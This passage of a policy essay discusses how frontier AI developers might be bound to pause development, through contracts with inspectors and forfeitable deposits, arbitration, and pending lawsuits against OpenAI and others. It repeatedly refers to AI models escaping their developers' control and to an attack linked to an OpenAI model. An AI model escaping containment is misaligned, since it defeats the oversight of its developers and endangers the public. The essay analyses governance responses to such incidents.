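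A developer that didn't sign, such as Meta or xAI in this example, could gain up to three months on the leaders. The rule that ends the pause early protects the signers from being overtaken, but it also lets any outsider cut the pause short by taking the lead.

The companies could also disagree about whether the trigger had been met. The company whose model escaped would say that the incident was minor, while a rival that was behind would say it was serious. Letting the inspector decide avoids a vote among competitors but puts great pressure on a small nonprofit. Since the other two companies would share the forfeited $13.6 billion, they would have a reason to make false accusations. The contract should let them go to arbitration only with evidence from the inspector or an employee. Even with that limit, they would be more willing to enforce the contract than the clothing brands were.

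The companies and the government would first have to agree to any of these arrangements. In June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios, yet Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The Trump administration would also have to approve a section 708 agreement meant to hold American AI back. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei already supports, would be easier to get signed than a pause, and the same deposit, inspector and arbitrator could enforce it.

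### Could the pending lawsuits bind several companies?

A court decree would not depend on companies volunteering. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*). A settlement could require inspections, limits on testing or a pause after the next escape. But, like the cap on Wells Fargo, it would restrain only one company.

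Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on warnings from the companies' own executives. The five companies are the right defendants for a joint decree, but the plaintiffs are in a weaker position than the government was against the diesel engine makers. Under the California law, private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property, and they cannot collect damages. A judge is also likely to think that legislators should decide whether a whole industry may continue. And the nonprofits cannot withhold certificates, as the EPA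 can.

California could combine the advantages of both cases by suing the other developers and offering all of them the same settlement. Amodei has admitted that other companies have had incidents like OpenAI's, so the state might find grounds for several cases, though less serious incidents would make weaker cases. The companies might accept terms they have already endorsed, such as embedded evaluators and a waiting period. A state's signature would also help protect them from antitrust claims, as it did for the cigarette makers. Subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* are already suing four of the five developers for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

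One reluctant company could undermine the plan by fighting its case in court for years. The state could address this by making the burdensome terms take effect only once all five companies were bound, but that would give the reluctant company a veto. A better rule would start those terms at once and let the other four withdraw after a year if the reluctant company was still not bound.

New legislation would not necessarily end these cases. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from liability for harm it carelessly causes. Time is a more serious obstacle. The diesel makers settled about a year after the first suspicious test, which was quick for a case of that size. Lifland and colleagues' median forecasts for AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers all fall in 2027, with the earliest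 in May. If they are right, a decree that took as long as the diesel settlement would probably come too late to slow the work that worries them most. SB 27's limits would start on 1 April 2027, if the legislature passes the bill in time.
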